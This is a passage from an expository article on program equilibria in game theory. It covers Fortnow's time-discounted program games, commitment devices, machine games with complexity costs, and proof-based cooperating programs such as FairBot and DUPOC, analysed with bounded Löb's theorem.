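| 1.1 | 9.5 × 10¹⁰ |
| 1.001 | 1.0 × 10⁹ |
| 1 | None |

Each player must stay below their own limit on running time. In the lopsided agreement, Row always cooperates and gets 1.5, while Column gets 2.25. Row's limit is about half of Column's, so the agreement breaks down when Row's program takes more than 4.1 × 10¹¹ steps, even though Column would still be willing to continue.

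Because only the ratio of the payoffs matters, adding a constant to every payoff lowers the limit. If every payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma were 10 units higher, mutual cooperation would give 12 and mutual defection 11. The gain from cooperating would still be 1 unit, but the limit would fall from 6.9 × 10¹¹ to 8.7 × 10¹⁰ steps, because delay would discount the 10 guaranteed units as well as the extra one.

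Fortnow uses the same δ for both players. In a later model, where programs do not read each other, Fortnow and Santhanam gave each player a separate δ because it depends on technology as well as patience. Suppose both players' payoffs halve after one second of real time, but one computer performs a million operations per second and the other a trillion. The two values of δ are then roughly 1 − 10⁻⁶ and 1 − 10⁻¹². In a program game, a million-step check would reduce the payoff of the player with the faster computer by about two millionths of a unit, as before. The same check would take the slower computer a second and halve that player's payoff from 2 to 1, which is no more than the player would get by defecting immediately, so cooperation depends on the slower computer.

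### Why dropping the check does not pay

Unlike a charge for states, discounting by time gives players no reason to delete an unused punishment, because lines 2 and 3 take no time unless the program runs them. But the check in line 1 runs every time, so a player might want to remove it. If Column is going to cooperate anyway, Row seems to have no reason to run a million steps to find out.

The reason is that Column's program reads Row's text. Suppose Column submits the agreed program, and consider what Row could submit.

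| Row's program | What Column's program does | Row's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| The agreed program | Finds that the texts match, and cooperates | 1.999998 |
| CooperateBot | Finds a different text, runs it, and defects | 0 |
| The agreed program without its punishment lines | Finds a different text, runs it, and defects | 0 |
| DefectBot | Finds a different text, runs it, and defects | Almost 1 |

Row saves two millionths of a unit by submitting CooperateBot but loses two units. CooperateBot would act exactly as the agreed program does, but Column's program punishes it because its text is different.

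### Slow programs can be locked in

Because of the identity check, programs that waste time can also be an equilibrium. This follows from Fortnow's rules but does not appear in his paper. Suppose both players submit a version of the agreed program that begins with a useless loop of 10¹¹ steps. Each gets 2 × e^(−0.1), or about 1.81. Removing the loop would raise Row's payoff to almost 2 if Column's program still cooperated. But Row's program would no longer match the agreed text, so Column's program would defect and Row would get at most 1. Neither player can gain by removing the loop alone, so the two slow programs are an equilibrium.

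The loop can be up to about 6.9 × 10¹¹ steps long, minus the running time of the rest of the program. At 6 × 10¹¹ steps the players get only about 1.10 each, hardly better than defecting. Both would do better by switching to the quick version together, but a Nash equilibrium rules out only gains from one player switching alone.

Discounting payoffs by running time therefore does not by itself lead players to choose fast programs. Both fast and slow programs can form equilibria, so the players have to choose a fast one when they agree on the program text.

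### How low the punishment can go

Fortnow's paper is inconsistent about the punishment payoff in the theorem. He describes the theorem as covering payoffs down to the "pure minimax", but states the condition on the correlated play in terms of the "pure maximin". The formulas he gives under the two names are both minimax formulas, and the one for player 1 contains player 2's payoffs and vice versa.

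The proof shows which bound is the right one. Suppose player 1 submits a different text. Player 2's program runs it, finds the action a₁, and only then chooses a reply. Player 1 can therefore expect the worst possible reply to any action, and does best to choose the action whose worst reply hurts least. The punishment payoff is

w₁ = max over a₁ of ( min over a₂ of u₁(a₁, a₂) ),

where neither player randomises. This is the pure maximin. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating brings at worst 0 and defecting brings at worst 1, so w₁ is 1, the same as under Tennenholtz's definition.

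The versions differ in the earlier game of matching heads or tails, which game theorists call matching pennies, here with 1 for Column whenever Row gets 0. Row's punishment payoff depends on what Column can do:

| How Column can punish Row | Row's punishment payoff |
|---|---|
| Fix one side, and let Row reply (pure minimax) | 1 |
| Toss a coin that Row cannot see (mixed minimax) | ½ |
| Find out Row's choice first, and then reply (pure maximin) | 0 |

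Column's punishment payoffs are the same. The two players' payoffs always add up to 1. If the punishment payoff were defined as the pure minimax, both players would have to get at least 1, which is impossible, so the theorem would not apply to any outcome. With the mixed minimax, each player would have to get exactly ½. With the pure maximin, which the proof supports, the players can divide the 1 unit in almost any way.

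For example, the players can agree that their choices will match three times out of four, so that Row gets ¾ and Column gets ¼. Column could guarantee ½ in the ordinary game by tossing a coin, but programs cannot randomise, so Column would have to toss the coin before submitting a program. Row's program would then find the result by running Column's program. Column gets 0 from any program other than the agreed one and therefore accepts ¼. The agreement holds however long the programs run, because ¼ × δᵗ is greater than 0 for every t.

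The harsher punishment thus depends on the rule that programs can't toss coins while running. Without that rule, Column could submit a program that tosses a coin. Row's program could still simulate it, but the simulated toss would differ from the real one half the time, so Column would get ½ on average.

### The commitment folk theorem

The lottery in Fortnow's proof adapts an idea by Kalai and colleagues, who circulated a version of their own folk theorem in 2007. In their model, players choose commitment devices instead of programs. A commitment device is a rule that specifies an action against every device the opponent could choose.

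Their example is a divorce in which each side can hire a lawyer. A tough lawyer is always aggressive. A flexible lawyer cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards everyone else, including people without a lawyer. With the payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma, both sides hiring flexible lawyers is an equilibrium, for the same reason that two CliqueBots are.

In the model of Kalai and colleagues, a device responds to the opponent's device rather than to the action that device produces, which avoids contradictions. They give the example of two shops that both advertise a price $50 below whatever the other charges. No pair of prices makes both advertisements true. Such an advertisement is not a valid device in their model, because it does not specify a price against an identical advertisement. Every valid device specifies a response to every opposing device, so no device can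 run forever. The model does not consider how long it takes to find the response.

Each device in their proof contains the agreed correlated play, a number between 0 and 1, and a fallback action. If the players name the same play, the devices add the two numbers and drop any whole unit, so that 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3. The result determines which pair of actions they play. A player who picks a number at random makes the result random, whatever number the other picks, just as with the exclusive-or. If the players name different plays, both devices use their fallback actions. Each player draws the fallback action in advance from the randomised strategy that punishes the other most harshly.

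The devices never react to the other player's fallback action, so the punishment remains unpredictable. Kalai and colleagues also require commitment to be voluntary, so players can play the base game as usual, and the opponent's device cannot react to their action. In the divorce example, a lawyer can see that the other side has no lawyer but not whether that side intends to cooperate. In matching pennies, a player can therefore always toss a coin in private and get ½, so ½ each is the only equilibrium payoff. Players in Fortnow's game lack this privacy because the opponent's program can run whatever they submit.

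The two theorems therefore cover different payoffs. Kalai and colleagues describe a game between a trend setter and a copier, who each choose style A, style B or neither. If both choose a style, the copier gets 3 and the trend setter 1 when the styles match, and the reverse when they differ. A player who is alone in choosing a style gets 10, and the other gets 0. If neither chooses a style, both get 0. The following results are possible:

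- Tennenholtz's programs, which randomise separately, can give the players at most 3.125 each if they are to be paid equally.
- Commitment devices can give them 5 each. The equilibrium payoffs fill the triangle with corners (2, 2), (2, 8) and (8, 2), because each player can guarantee an average of 2 by tossing a coin between the styles.
- By the bound derived above, Fortnow's programs can come as close as the players like to any point in the larger triangle with corners (1, 1), (1, 9) and (9, 1). An opponent who can see which style a player has chosen can hold that player to 1.

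In return, the commitment theorem applies to every finite two-player game, with no conditions on the payoffs, and the players get exactly the payoffs they agreed on. Kalai and colleagues also say that the technique extends to more than two players if the punishers can coordinate, a case that Fortnow left open.

Kalai and colleagues consider computation in one variant, where the probabilities are multiples of 1/n and the number of devices is finite. They show that a computer can work out the devices' actions in time that grows only as a power of log n, so even very precise lotteries take little computation. If running time reduced payoffs even slightly, their theorem would need a condition like Fortnow's, because a player whose agreed payoff equalled the punishment payoff would do better to skip the computation and play the base game directly.

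## What the discount rules out, and what it adds

Fortnow's folk theorem does not cover games in which a player can never get more than the punishment payoff. Fortnow shows why with a game in which each player has two actions.

### A player who cannot pay for a check

Row chooses between U and D, and Column between L and R. Row's payoff comes first.

| | Column plays L | Column plays R |
|---|---|---|
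| Row plays U | 1, 5 | 1, 4 |
| Row plays D | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |

Row gets 1 by playing U, whatever Column does, and no outcome gives Row more, so Row's punishment payoff is also Row's highest possible payoff. Column's punishment payoff is also 1, because Row can play D.

Suppose the players aim for payoffs of (1, 3), which they can get if Column always plays R while Row plays U with probability 2/3 and D with probability 1/3. Column would then do better by switching to L, which raises its average payoff from 3 to 3.67.

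If computation is free, Tennenholtz's programs prevent the switch. Row's program reads Column's text and plays D if it differs from the agreed text, which gives Column a payoff of 1. Row has no reason to submit a different program, since no program gives Row more than 1.

Any discount, however slight, undoes this:

1. If Row's program takes t steps, Row gets at most δᵗ.
2. A program that plays U at once guarantees Row a payoff of 1 with almost no discount. Row prefers it to any program that takes the time to read Column's text.
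3. Row's program therefore acts at once, and Column can play L without being punished. L pays Column more than R if there is any chance that Row plays U.
4. Against L, Row gets 1 from U and 0 from D, so Row always plays U. The payoffs are almost (1, 5).

In the only other equilibrium outcome, Row always plays D and Column always plays R, which gives almost (1, 1). Column therefore gets almost 5 or almost 1, and the payoffs are not close to (1, 3) for any δ below 1.

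In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who drops the check loses the opponent's cooperation. Here Column's program can also detect the missing check, but it can't push Row's payoff below 1. A tie-break in favour of faster programs would have the same effect as the discount, because Row gets 1 with or without the check.

Losing the agreement in Fortnow's game harms neither player, since (1, 5) is better for Column and no worse for Row. The same reasoning can also rule out agreements that the players would want. Suppose Row has one unit and can keep it or lend it to Column without interest. Row ends up with 1 by keeping the unit or being repaid, and 0 if Column does not repay. Column gets 2 without the loan, 4 by repaying it, and 5 by not repaying.

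Without a discount, Row's program can check that Column has submitted the agreed program, which repays, and lend only if it has. The payoffs are then (1, 4). With a discount, Row does better to keep the unit at once than to run the check, and if Row's program lends without checking, Column does better not to repay. Row therefore keeps the unit, and the payoffs are almost (1, 2).

A little interest solves the problem. If Column repays 1.01, then at Fortnow's suggested δ of 1 − 10⁻¹², Row can run about 10¹⁰ steps before the discount cancels the interest, which is far more than Row needs to check the text.

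### Payoffs at the edge

A similar but tiny loss occurs in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose Row always cooperates and Column cooperates half the time, so Row gets 1 and Column gets 2.5. Row could get almost exactly 1 by submitting DefectBot, so Row will not run a check to get the same amount.

The players can get around this by having Column cooperate slightly more often. If the check takes a million steps and δ is 1 − 10⁻¹², Row needs a payoff just above 1.000001, so Column has to cooperate with probability just above 0.5000005. This lowers Column's payoff by about half a millionth of a unit.

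Most games have room for this adjustment. In the game with U and D there is none, because no outcome gives Row anything extra.

A payoff exactly at the punishment level can still occur in equilibrium if a player gets it without computing, as with two DefectBots, or if the punishment payoff is 0, because discounting leaves 0 unchanged.

### Games that take too long to solve

In the examples so far, the players know what to do, and the only computation is the check. In other games, working out a good action takes a lot of computation. Fortnow's example is chess, where a win is worth 100, a draw 50 and a loss 1. Ordinary game theory predicts perfect play because it ignores the time players would need to search every possible continuation.

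With a δ of 1 − 10⁻¹², a win that takes more than about 4.6 trillion steps is worth less than the 1 a player gets by resigning at once. Searching the whole game would take far longer, so perfect play is not an equilibrium unless there is a quick way to find perfect moves. Fortnow assumes there isn't one, but nobody has proved this.

Fortnow expects players to search a few moves ahead, estimate how good the resulting positions are, and stop when further thought would reduce their payoff by more than it is likely to add. This resembles how people and computers play, but he does not prove that it is an equilibrium and thinks an exact description would be extremely difficult.

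### The Largest Integer game

The discounted model also has equilibria in games that otherwise have none. In Fortnow's Largest Integer game, each player names an integer. The player with the larger integer gets 100 and the other gets 0. If they tie, each gets 50.

Without programs, the game has no Nash equilibrium. Even if Column picks a number at random, Row can name a number so large that Row almost certainly wins, and Column can do the same to Row. Each player can therefore get nearly 100 against any strategy the other uses. But the two payoffs always add up to 100, so in any pair of strategies at least one player gets 50 or less and could gain nearly 50 by switching.

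Tennenholtz's programs do not help. They cannot run the opponent's program, so a program that punishes an opponent whose text differs from its own must choose its number without access to the opponent's number. Column can always submit a program that names a larger one.

Fortnow's programs can wait to see the opponent's number:

```
1  if opponent_text is not the agreed text:
2      n = opponent_program(text_1, text_2)
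3      play n + 1
4  else:
5      play 1
```

If both players submit this program, both play 1 and split the pot. If the program takes a million steps, each player gets 49.99995 with δ = 1 − 10⁻¹².

If Column submits something else, Column gets 0, because either its program names a number and Row's program names the next one up, or its program never acts. A program that tries to outbid Row by running Row's program first never acts, since that starts the endless regress.

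This equilibrium relies on the model letting a program run its opponent and giving 0 to a program that never acts. The gradual discount is not essential. If payoffs were not discounted for programs that eventually act, the same pair would still be an equilibrium, and each would get exactly 50.

Fortnow adds that a general folk theorem holds for this game. For example, the lottery from his main proof could decide who plays 2 and who plays 1, so that Row wins three times out of four. Column would accept an average payoff of 25, since any other program it could submit gets 0.

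A player who departs from the agreement gets 0, so the programs can contain useless loops of any length and still be in equilibrium. This is not true of mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. For example, two copies of a program with a loop of 10¹³ steps are an equilibrium, although each player gets only about 0.002.

As with Fortnow's punishment in matching pennies, the threat in line 3 works only because programs cannot toss coins while running.

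### Charging for time when programs cannot read each other

Fortnow later studied discounted time with the computer scientist Rahul Santhanam, in a model where programs cannot read each other. Each player submits a Turing machine that can toss coins and receives the players' discount rates as input.

The discount rate r = 1 − δ is the share of the payoff that a player loses with each step. As computers get faster, each step reduces the payoff less, so Fortnow and Santhanam study what happens as both players' rates approach 0. They call a pair of machines a uniform equilibrium if neither player can gain in this limit by switching to another machine, however the two rates shrink relative to each other. In a strong uniform equilibrium, this holds even if a player can choose a new machine for each pair of rates.

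They prove that for every Nash equilibrium of a finite game, there is a strong uniform equilibrium with the same payoffs in the limit. The machines ignore their input and output the original strategies. This takes a fixed time, so the loss from discounting shrinks to zero as the discount rates fall. A player cannot gain by switching machines, because discounting only lowers what they could get in the original game.

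In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two DefectBots are such an equilibrium. Two CooperateBots are not, because Column's machine has no information about which machine Row submitted, so Row gains almost one unit by switching to DefectBot. Discounting payoffs for computation time therefore does not produce cooperation in this game by itself. The cooperation in Fortnow's program game comes from reading the opponent's code, and the discount only limits how much reading is worthwhile.

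For infinite games, however, Fortnow and Santhanam prove that a uniform equilibrium exists whenever the actions can be listed one by one and the payoffs are bounded and computable. Very long computations are worth almost nothing after discounting, so players lose little by considering only a finite set of machines, to which Nash's theorem applies.

The bound on payoffs is necessary. If each player got 2ⁱ for naming the integer i, a larger number would always be worth the time it takes to write, and there would be no equilibrium.

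The Largest Integer game meets these conditions, but in every uniform equilibrium both players' payoffs approach 0. In an example from the slides for Fortnow and Santhanam's talk, both players name 2 to the power 1/r₁² + 1/r₂², where r₁ and r₂ are their discount rates. With both rates at 0.01, this number has about 20,000 binary digits. Writing them takes at least 20,000 steps, which discounts each player's payoff of 50 to less than 10⁻⁸⁵. A player who wants to win has to write a number at least as long, so the prize of 100 is also discounted to less than 10⁻⁸⁵.

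Shorter numbers would leave the players with more, but either player could then win the whole pot by adding a few digits, which takes little extra time. So they keep outbidding each other until the time spent has used up the value of the prize.

Reading code prevents this race. In Fortnow's version, Row can safely play 1 because Row's program will outbid Column if Column has submitted something else. Without readable code, each player has to write a number long enough to discourage the other in advance. Checking the code uses up a tiny part of the pot, while the race uses up all of it.

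Fortnow's equilibrium is exact for a particular δ, while a uniform equilibrium only has to hold in the limit. This difference in definitions does not explain the lost pot, because Row could still double the payoff by playing 2 against a machine that plays 1 without reading Row's program.

### Why a faster computer acts like patience

Fortnow and Santhanam give each player a separate discount rate, partly because players may have different roles. In cryptography, for example, an attacker may be willing to spend much longer on a message than the people who sent it.

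The other reason is the speed of their computers. If a one-second delay reduces a player's payoff by a small share ρ and the player's computer runs s steps per second, each step reduces the payoff by a share of about ρ/s. Doubling the computer's speed therefore has the same effect as halving ρ.

Unequal discount rates can determine who wins the Largest Integer game. Suppose Row loses one part in 10⁴ of the payoff per step and Column loses one part in 10⁹. Column can write a number with a million binary digits and still keep about 99.9 of the prize of 100. Row would need at least a million steps to beat it, and the prize would then be worth less than 10⁻⁴⁰ to Row. Fortnow and Santhanam find equilibria in which Column wins this way when Column's rate is below the square of Row's.

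They apply the model mainly to a game in which Alice names an integer and Bob tries to factor it. The winner gets 2 and the loser 1. In ordinary game theory Bob always wins, because he can factor any number given enough time. Suppose Bob's discount rate is a fixed power of Alice's, so that he can take more steps than she can without losing much of his payoff, but not exponentially more. If factoring is easy on average, Bob wins in every uniform equilibrium. If it is hard on average, there is also a uniform equilibrium in which Alice names a long random number and Bob gives up at once.

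### Negative payoffs

Fortnow's model and the one he developed with Santhanam both exclude negative payoffs, which would reward delay. Subtracting 3 from every payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma turns it into a game about years in prison: 1 year each for mutual cooperation, 2 each for mutual defection, none for a lone defector, and 3 for a lone cooperator.

Under Fortnow's rules, two DefectBots would no longer be an equilibrium. Each player would get almost −2, but could get about −0.74 by switching to a program that runs for a trillion steps before defecting, or 0 by switching to one that never acts. Two programs that run forever would be an equilibrium, since 0 is the best payoff in the game.

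Fortnow and Santhanam exclude negative payoffs because it is hard to say what should happen when one player has acted and the other never does, not because of the delay itself. If all payoffs are positive, every player acts within a finite time in equilibrium. They suggest that players could instead rank outcomes and times directly, without numerical payoffs, but consider this mathematically cumbersome.

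Subtracting a cost for computation avoids the problem, because delay then always lowers a player's payoff. For example, a player who loses 2 units and has a computation cost of 0.1 ends up with −2.1.

### Charging for other kinds of complexity

Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass, computer scientists at Cornell University, developed a more general model called a machine game. Players again submit Turing machines that cannot read each other. A player's payoff can depend on any measure of complexity, such as running time, memory or program length. The payoff can also include a penalty for switching from a familiar strategy to a new one.

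In Halpern and Pass's model, a player's payoff can also depend on the complexity of the other players' machines. An early draft, *Game Theory with Costly Computation* (2008), gives the example of a player who needs to solve a problem before an opponent does. In Fortnow's model, the only running time that affects a player's payoff is the player's own.

This generality is a drawback because a suitable choice of costs can explain almost anything. Halpern and Pass point out that if every other strategy is costly enough, any combination of strategies that machines can carry out is an equilibrium. They reply that people do keep using strategies they know are imperfect because switching is a nuisance. Still, the model makes no predictions until someone specifies the costs.

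### When randomising costs extra

Machine games may have no equilibrium, even when each player has only a few actions. Halpern and Pass show this with rock-paper-scissors, where a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. They subtract 1 from a player's payoff if the player's machine always plays the same action, and 2 if it randomises.

Without these costs, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose each action with probability 1/3. With the costs, each player gets −2 from playing this way. Row can get −1 by switching to always playing rock, which still wins as often as it loses.

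Rock-paper-scissors has no equilibrium when randomising takes more computation time than playing a fixed action. At least one fixed action does as well against the opponent as any random mixture and incurs a smaller time penalty, so neither player would randomise in equilibrium. But if both play fixed actions, at least one of them is not winning and can switch to the action that beats the other's. If Row plays rock, Column plays paper, Row then prefers scissors, and so on. Halpern and Pass (2018), in *Sequential Equilibrium in Computational Games*, repeat the argument with an arbitrarily small extra penalty for randomising.

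Rock-paper-scissors can lack an exact equilibrium even without a direct charge for randomness. Suppose the first 10,000 steps are free and every later step costs something. A machine that tosses fair coins cannot produce probabilities of exactly 1/3 within a fixed number of tosses, because the number of possible sequences is a power of 2, which is not divisible by 3. It can come extremely close, for example by tossing two coins, assigning three of the four results to rock, paper and scissors, and tossing again after the fourth. But any imbalance, however small, gives the opponent a better fixed action, so the game has no exact equilibrium. The players can still come so close to one that neither could gain a noticeable amount by switching.

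An equilibrium does exist if randomising is free. More precisely, Halpern and Pass assume that the payoffs are computable, that each player has finitely many deterministic machines and finitely many possible pieces of private information, and that a player who picks a machine at random pays only for the one picked. The costs can then be included in an ordinary finite payoff table, so Nash's theorem applies. Some equilibria use probabilities that no machine can compute, but Halpern and Pass prove that there is always an equilibrium with computable probabilities. In rock-paper-scissors, each player would pay 1 whichever action came up, and choosing each action with probability 1/3 would again be an equilibrium.

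Fortnow's lottery also relies on randomising carrying no penalty. If choosing a random string lowered a player's payoff even slightly compared with writing a fixed one, each player would write a fixed string and leave the randomising to the other, and the lottery would fail. Agreements that need no lottery, such as mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, would survive.

### Cooperation when memory costs something

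Halpern and Pass also apply their model to a Prisoner's Dilemma that lasts a known number of rounds. Neyman made cooperation possible in such a game by capping the size of the players' machines, and Halpern and Pass do so by charging for memory.

In their version of the game, each player gets 3 for mutual cooperation and −3 for mutual defection. If only one player defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets −5. They multiply the payoff from round m by dᵐ, where d is between 0.5 and 1, so later rounds count for less. Unlike Fortnow's δ, which discounts steps of computation, d discounts rounds of play.

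In each round, a machine receives the opponent's previous move as input, so tit-for-tat can copy that move without remembering anything. Any machine that uses memory incurs a charge of at least α.

Two copies of tit-for-tat cooperate throughout. There are two ways in which Row might try to improve on this:

- Row can cooperate until the last round and then defect. This gains 2 in round N, which is worth 2dᴺ. But Row's machine has to keep track of the round number, which costs at least α.
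- Row can use a machine without memory that sometimes defects. Such a machine cannot single out the last round, so it is at least as likely to defect in the round before. Defecting earlier gains 2 but costs at least 6 in the next round.

Halpern and Pass show that two copies of tit-for-tat are an equilibrium if the charge α is at least 2dᴺ and there are more than two rounds. This threshold falls quickly as the game gets longer, so a small charge may not be enough in a short game. With d at 0.99, the threshold is about 0.73 for 100 rounds and less than 0.0001 for 1,000.

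The result holds only if the charge for tit-for-tat is no higher than the charge for simpler machines. Halpern and Pass allow further charges for randomness or computation, but only on machines more complicated than tit-for-tat. If there were also a charge for reading the opponent's last move, a pair of tit-for-tat machines would no longer be an equilibrium, just as under Rubinstein's charge for states.

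Halpern and Pass suggest testing their explanation by showing players a counter with the number of rounds left. If people cooperate because keeping track of the rounds takes effort, a counter should change how they play.

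## Proof search under a length limit (2014 to 2026)

Fortnow's equilibrium programs are as fragile as CliqueBot, since a trivial difference in their text makes two of them defect against each other. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) gives the example of a difference in comments, which do not affect what a program does. Two CliqueBots also defect against each other if one is written in C++ and the other in Python. Barasz and colleagues compare a population of CliqueBots to a war between incompatible cliques.

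Identity checks can also lock players into slow programs, because removing even a useless loop changes a program's text and makes it fail the check. A program that checked its opponent's behaviour instead could keep cooperating after such an improvement. It could do this without running the opponent's program by searching for a mathematical proof of what that program will do.

### FairBot

FairBot, as Barasz and colleagues define it, cooperates if there is a proof that the opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects:

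`if PA proves "opponent_program(my_text) == C" then C else D`

Peano Arithmetic (PA) is a standard set of axioms about whole numbers. One can use it to prove facts about programs because every program and every proof can be encoded as a number.

If everything PA proves is true, FairBot never cooperates with a defector. A player who faces FairBot therefore gets at most 2, and two FairBots that cooperate are an equilibrium.

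Two FairBots do cooperate, though this is less obvious. A proof that Row's FairBot cooperates seems to require a proof that Column's does, which seems to require a proof that Row's does, and so on. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists whether two FairBots would cooperate, and at first none of them reached the right answer by a valid argument.

### Löb's theorem

Logicians write □P for the statement "P has a proof", which here means a proof in PA. Since proofs are encoded as numbers, □P is itself a statement about numbers, and PA can prove things about it. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved the following:

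If PA proves □P → P, then PA proves P.

The arrow means "if … then". If PA can prove that a statement would be true if it had a proof, then PA can prove the statement.

This is surprising because □P → P looks like something PA should be able to prove for every statement P. Critch gives the example of the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about prime numbers. If PA could prove "if the Riemann hypothesis has a proof, it is true", then by Löb's theorem PA could prove the hypothesis itself, even if it were false. So PA can prove □P → P only when it can already prove P.

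Löb's theorem shows that two FairBots cooperate. Let A be the statement "Row's FairBot cooperates with Column's" and B the statement "Column's FairBot cooperates with Row's".

1. PA proves □A → B, because Column's FairBot cooperates if there is a proof that Row's does. It proves □B → A for the same reason.
2. Anyone with a proof of "A and B" can easily derive a proof of A and a proof of B. So if "A and B" has a proof, both FairBots cooperate.
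3. PA can carry out this reasoning, so it proves □(A and B) → (A and B).
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A and B". Both FairBots find proofs and cooperate.

Barasz and colleagues credit this result to Vladimir Slepnev. The argument depends only on what the programs do when a proof exists, so it also works if the two players write FairBot differently or in different languages. There is no matching argument for mutual defection, because FairBot does not need a proof to defect.

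### PrudentBot

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot and gets 2, although it could get 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to avoid this. It cooperates only if there are proofs that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot and that the opponent defects against DefectBot. CooperateBot fails the second condition, so PrudentBot defects against it.

The proof of the second statement may use a stronger system, PA+1, which adds to PA the axiom that PA contains no contradiction. PrudentBot needs this axiom against opponents such as FairBot, which defects against DefectBot because no proof exists that DefectBot cooperates. If PA contained a contradiction, it would prove everything, including that DefectBot cooperates. A proof that FairBot defects must therefore rule out a contradiction in PA, and Gödel showed that PA cannot do this. With PA+1, PrudentBot cooperates with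 FairBot and with itself, whereas it would defect against itself if it used PA for both proofs.

### Capping the length of the proof

FairBot, as defined so far, is not strictly a program. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) points out that no algorithm can decide for every statement whether it has a proof. A program that kept searching for a proof would run forever against DefectBot. Under Fortnow's rules, its player would get 0 and DefectBot's player almost 3, so two such programs would not be an equilibrium.

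The usual solution is to search only proofs of up to k characters. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, call FairBot with this limit DUPOC, for "Defect Unless Proof Of Cooperation". Its search always ends, and it defects if it finds no proof of cooperation.

The check's result now depends on k as well as on the opponent. Critch and colleagues estimate that a proof that DefectBot defects takes more than 10 characters but fewer than a billion (about 200,000 pages). A proof that CooperateBot cooperates should be about as long. DUPOC therefore defects against CooperateBot if k is 10 and cooperates if k is a billion.

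Löb's theorem does not hold when proofs are limited to a single fixed length k. Let □ₖP mean "P has a proof of at most k characters", and suppose P is false. A very long proof in PA can check every string of up to k characters and confirm that none proves P. PA then proves □ₖP → P, because an implication is true whenever its first part is false. If Löb's theorem applied, PA would also prove P, which is false. A bounded version has to cover all values of k together.

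### Critch's bounded theorem

Critch proved such a version in 2016. Let p(k) be a statement that depends on k, such as "two copies of DUPOC with cap k cooperate", and let f(k) be a proof length that increases with k. His theorem, in outline, is:

If □_f(k) p(k) → p(k) has a single proof covering every k, then p(k) is provable for every k above some threshold.

The theorem requires f(k) to grow fast enough to leave room for the proofs about proofs in Löb's argument, which can be longer than the originals. If P has a proof of n characters, then the statement "P has a proof of at most n characters" has a proof of at most E(n) characters, where E is what Critch calls the proof expansion function. The proofs must also mention the number k, which takes about log₂ k binary digits. So f(k) has to grow faster than E(c log k) for every constant c > 0.

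Critch expects E(n) to be at most a fixed multiple of n in real theorem-proving software, because checking a proof mostly means comparing pieces of text. In that case f(k) only has to outgrow log k.

DUPOC easily meets this condition because it searches proofs of up to k characters, so f(k) is k. If a proof of at most k characters shows that two copies cooperate, both copies find it and cooperate. By Critch's theorem, they therefore cooperate for every k above some threshold. If k is too small for such a proof to fit, both defect.

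Critch also proved that two different programs of this kind cooperate, even with different caps, if both caps are above a threshold and each program extends its search when the opponent's text is long. A larger cap brings no advantage above this threshold, whereas with Howard's time-limited programs, whoever set the larger limit had an advantage.

Proof-based programs can cooperate with programs that use simulation. Oesterheld shows, ignoring the limit on proof length for simplicity, that DUPOC and ε-grounded FairBot cooperate. If DUPOC finds a proof that ε-grounded FairBot cooperates, DUPOC cooperates, and so ε-grounded FairBot does too. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists. PrudentBot needs a small change, because ε-grounded FairBot sometimes cooperates with DefectBot. Instead of requiring proof that its opponent always defects against DefectBot, it must require proof only that the opponent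 defects with some minimum probability, set no higher than 1 − ε. CliqueBot defects against all these programs, and they defect against it.

### How large k must be, and what the search costs

Nobody has calculated the threshold for DUPOC. Critch and colleagues use 10¹² as an example of a large k, and Critch's earlier paper uses 10¹⁰⁰, but neither is an estimate of the threshold. Critch and colleagues list finding a method for tracking the necessary proof lengths as an open problem.

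*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proves that a threshold exists for a specific proof system, again without calculating it. It shows that the overhead E(n) grows no faster than a polynomial of degree 16, which is enough for the theorem because k eventually outgrows the 16th power of log k. If the logarithm is to base 2, that happens only when k is about 3 × 10³². The real overhead may be much smaller, so this figure is not an estimate of the threshold.

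The time the search takes is a separate problem. In the simplest version, which Critch and colleagues use in their definitions, DUPOC checks every possible string to see whether it is a proof. The number of strings grows exponentially with their length, and an alphabet of 64 characters gives about 4.4 × 10¹² strings of seven characters. At Fortnow's suggested δ of 1 − 10⁻¹², mutual cooperation that takes more than about 6.9 × 10¹¹ steps is worth less than immediate defection. A program that tried the shortest strings first would pass this limit before it finished the seven-character strings, and even the proof that DefectBot defects is longer than seven characters. Two programs that search this way would therefore not be an equilibrium in Fortnow's game.

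Critch's theorem holds for any search order, and a better order could make the search much faster. Critch and colleagues note that two copies of DUPOC finish in a fraction of a second if both begin with the proof that they cooperate. But they acknowledge that this makes the programs less flexible, because the proof works only for opponents written in the expected way. This brings back some of the rigidity of an identity check. They conjecture that existing theorem-proving software could make two copies of DUPOC cooperate on an ordinary computer, but leave this as an open problem.

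Searching for proofs in a better order does not help when there is no proof to find. Against DefectBot, DUPOC has to rule out every string of up to k characters before it defects, which would take impossibly long if k were a billion. Under Fortnow's rules, DefectBot's player would still get about 1, but DUPOC's player would get almost nothing.

### CUPOD

Critch and colleagues also describe CUPOD ("Cooperate Unless Proof Of Defection"), the mirror image of DUPOC. It searches for a proof that the opponent defects against it, and cooperates if it finds none.

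When k is large, two CUPODs defect against each other, even though CUPOD never defects against a cooperator and so seems more generous than DUPOC. If there is a short enough proof that both defect, both find it and defect, so Critch's theorem guarantees that such a proof exists. Two DUPOCs cooperate for the same reason, because they search for a proof of cooperation.

These results are hard to guess. Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what two DUPOCs would do, and about 95% expected the search to run out and both programs to defect. They suggest that institutions should take such results into account before opening their internal rules to each other. Two institutions that cooperate unless they expect the other to defect may stop cooperating once they understand each other well.

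The paper itself contains a similar mistake about another of its programs, DIMCID, which defects if it finds a proof of "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". The paper's claim that DIMCID cooperates with CooperateBot is wrong when k is large, because Duclaux and colleagues prove that DIMCID then defects against every opponent. Their argument is that the quoted statement is true whenever DIMCID defects, since its first part is then false. A proof of the statement would make DIMCID defect and so make the statement true, whatever the opponent does.

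### DUPOC against CUPOD

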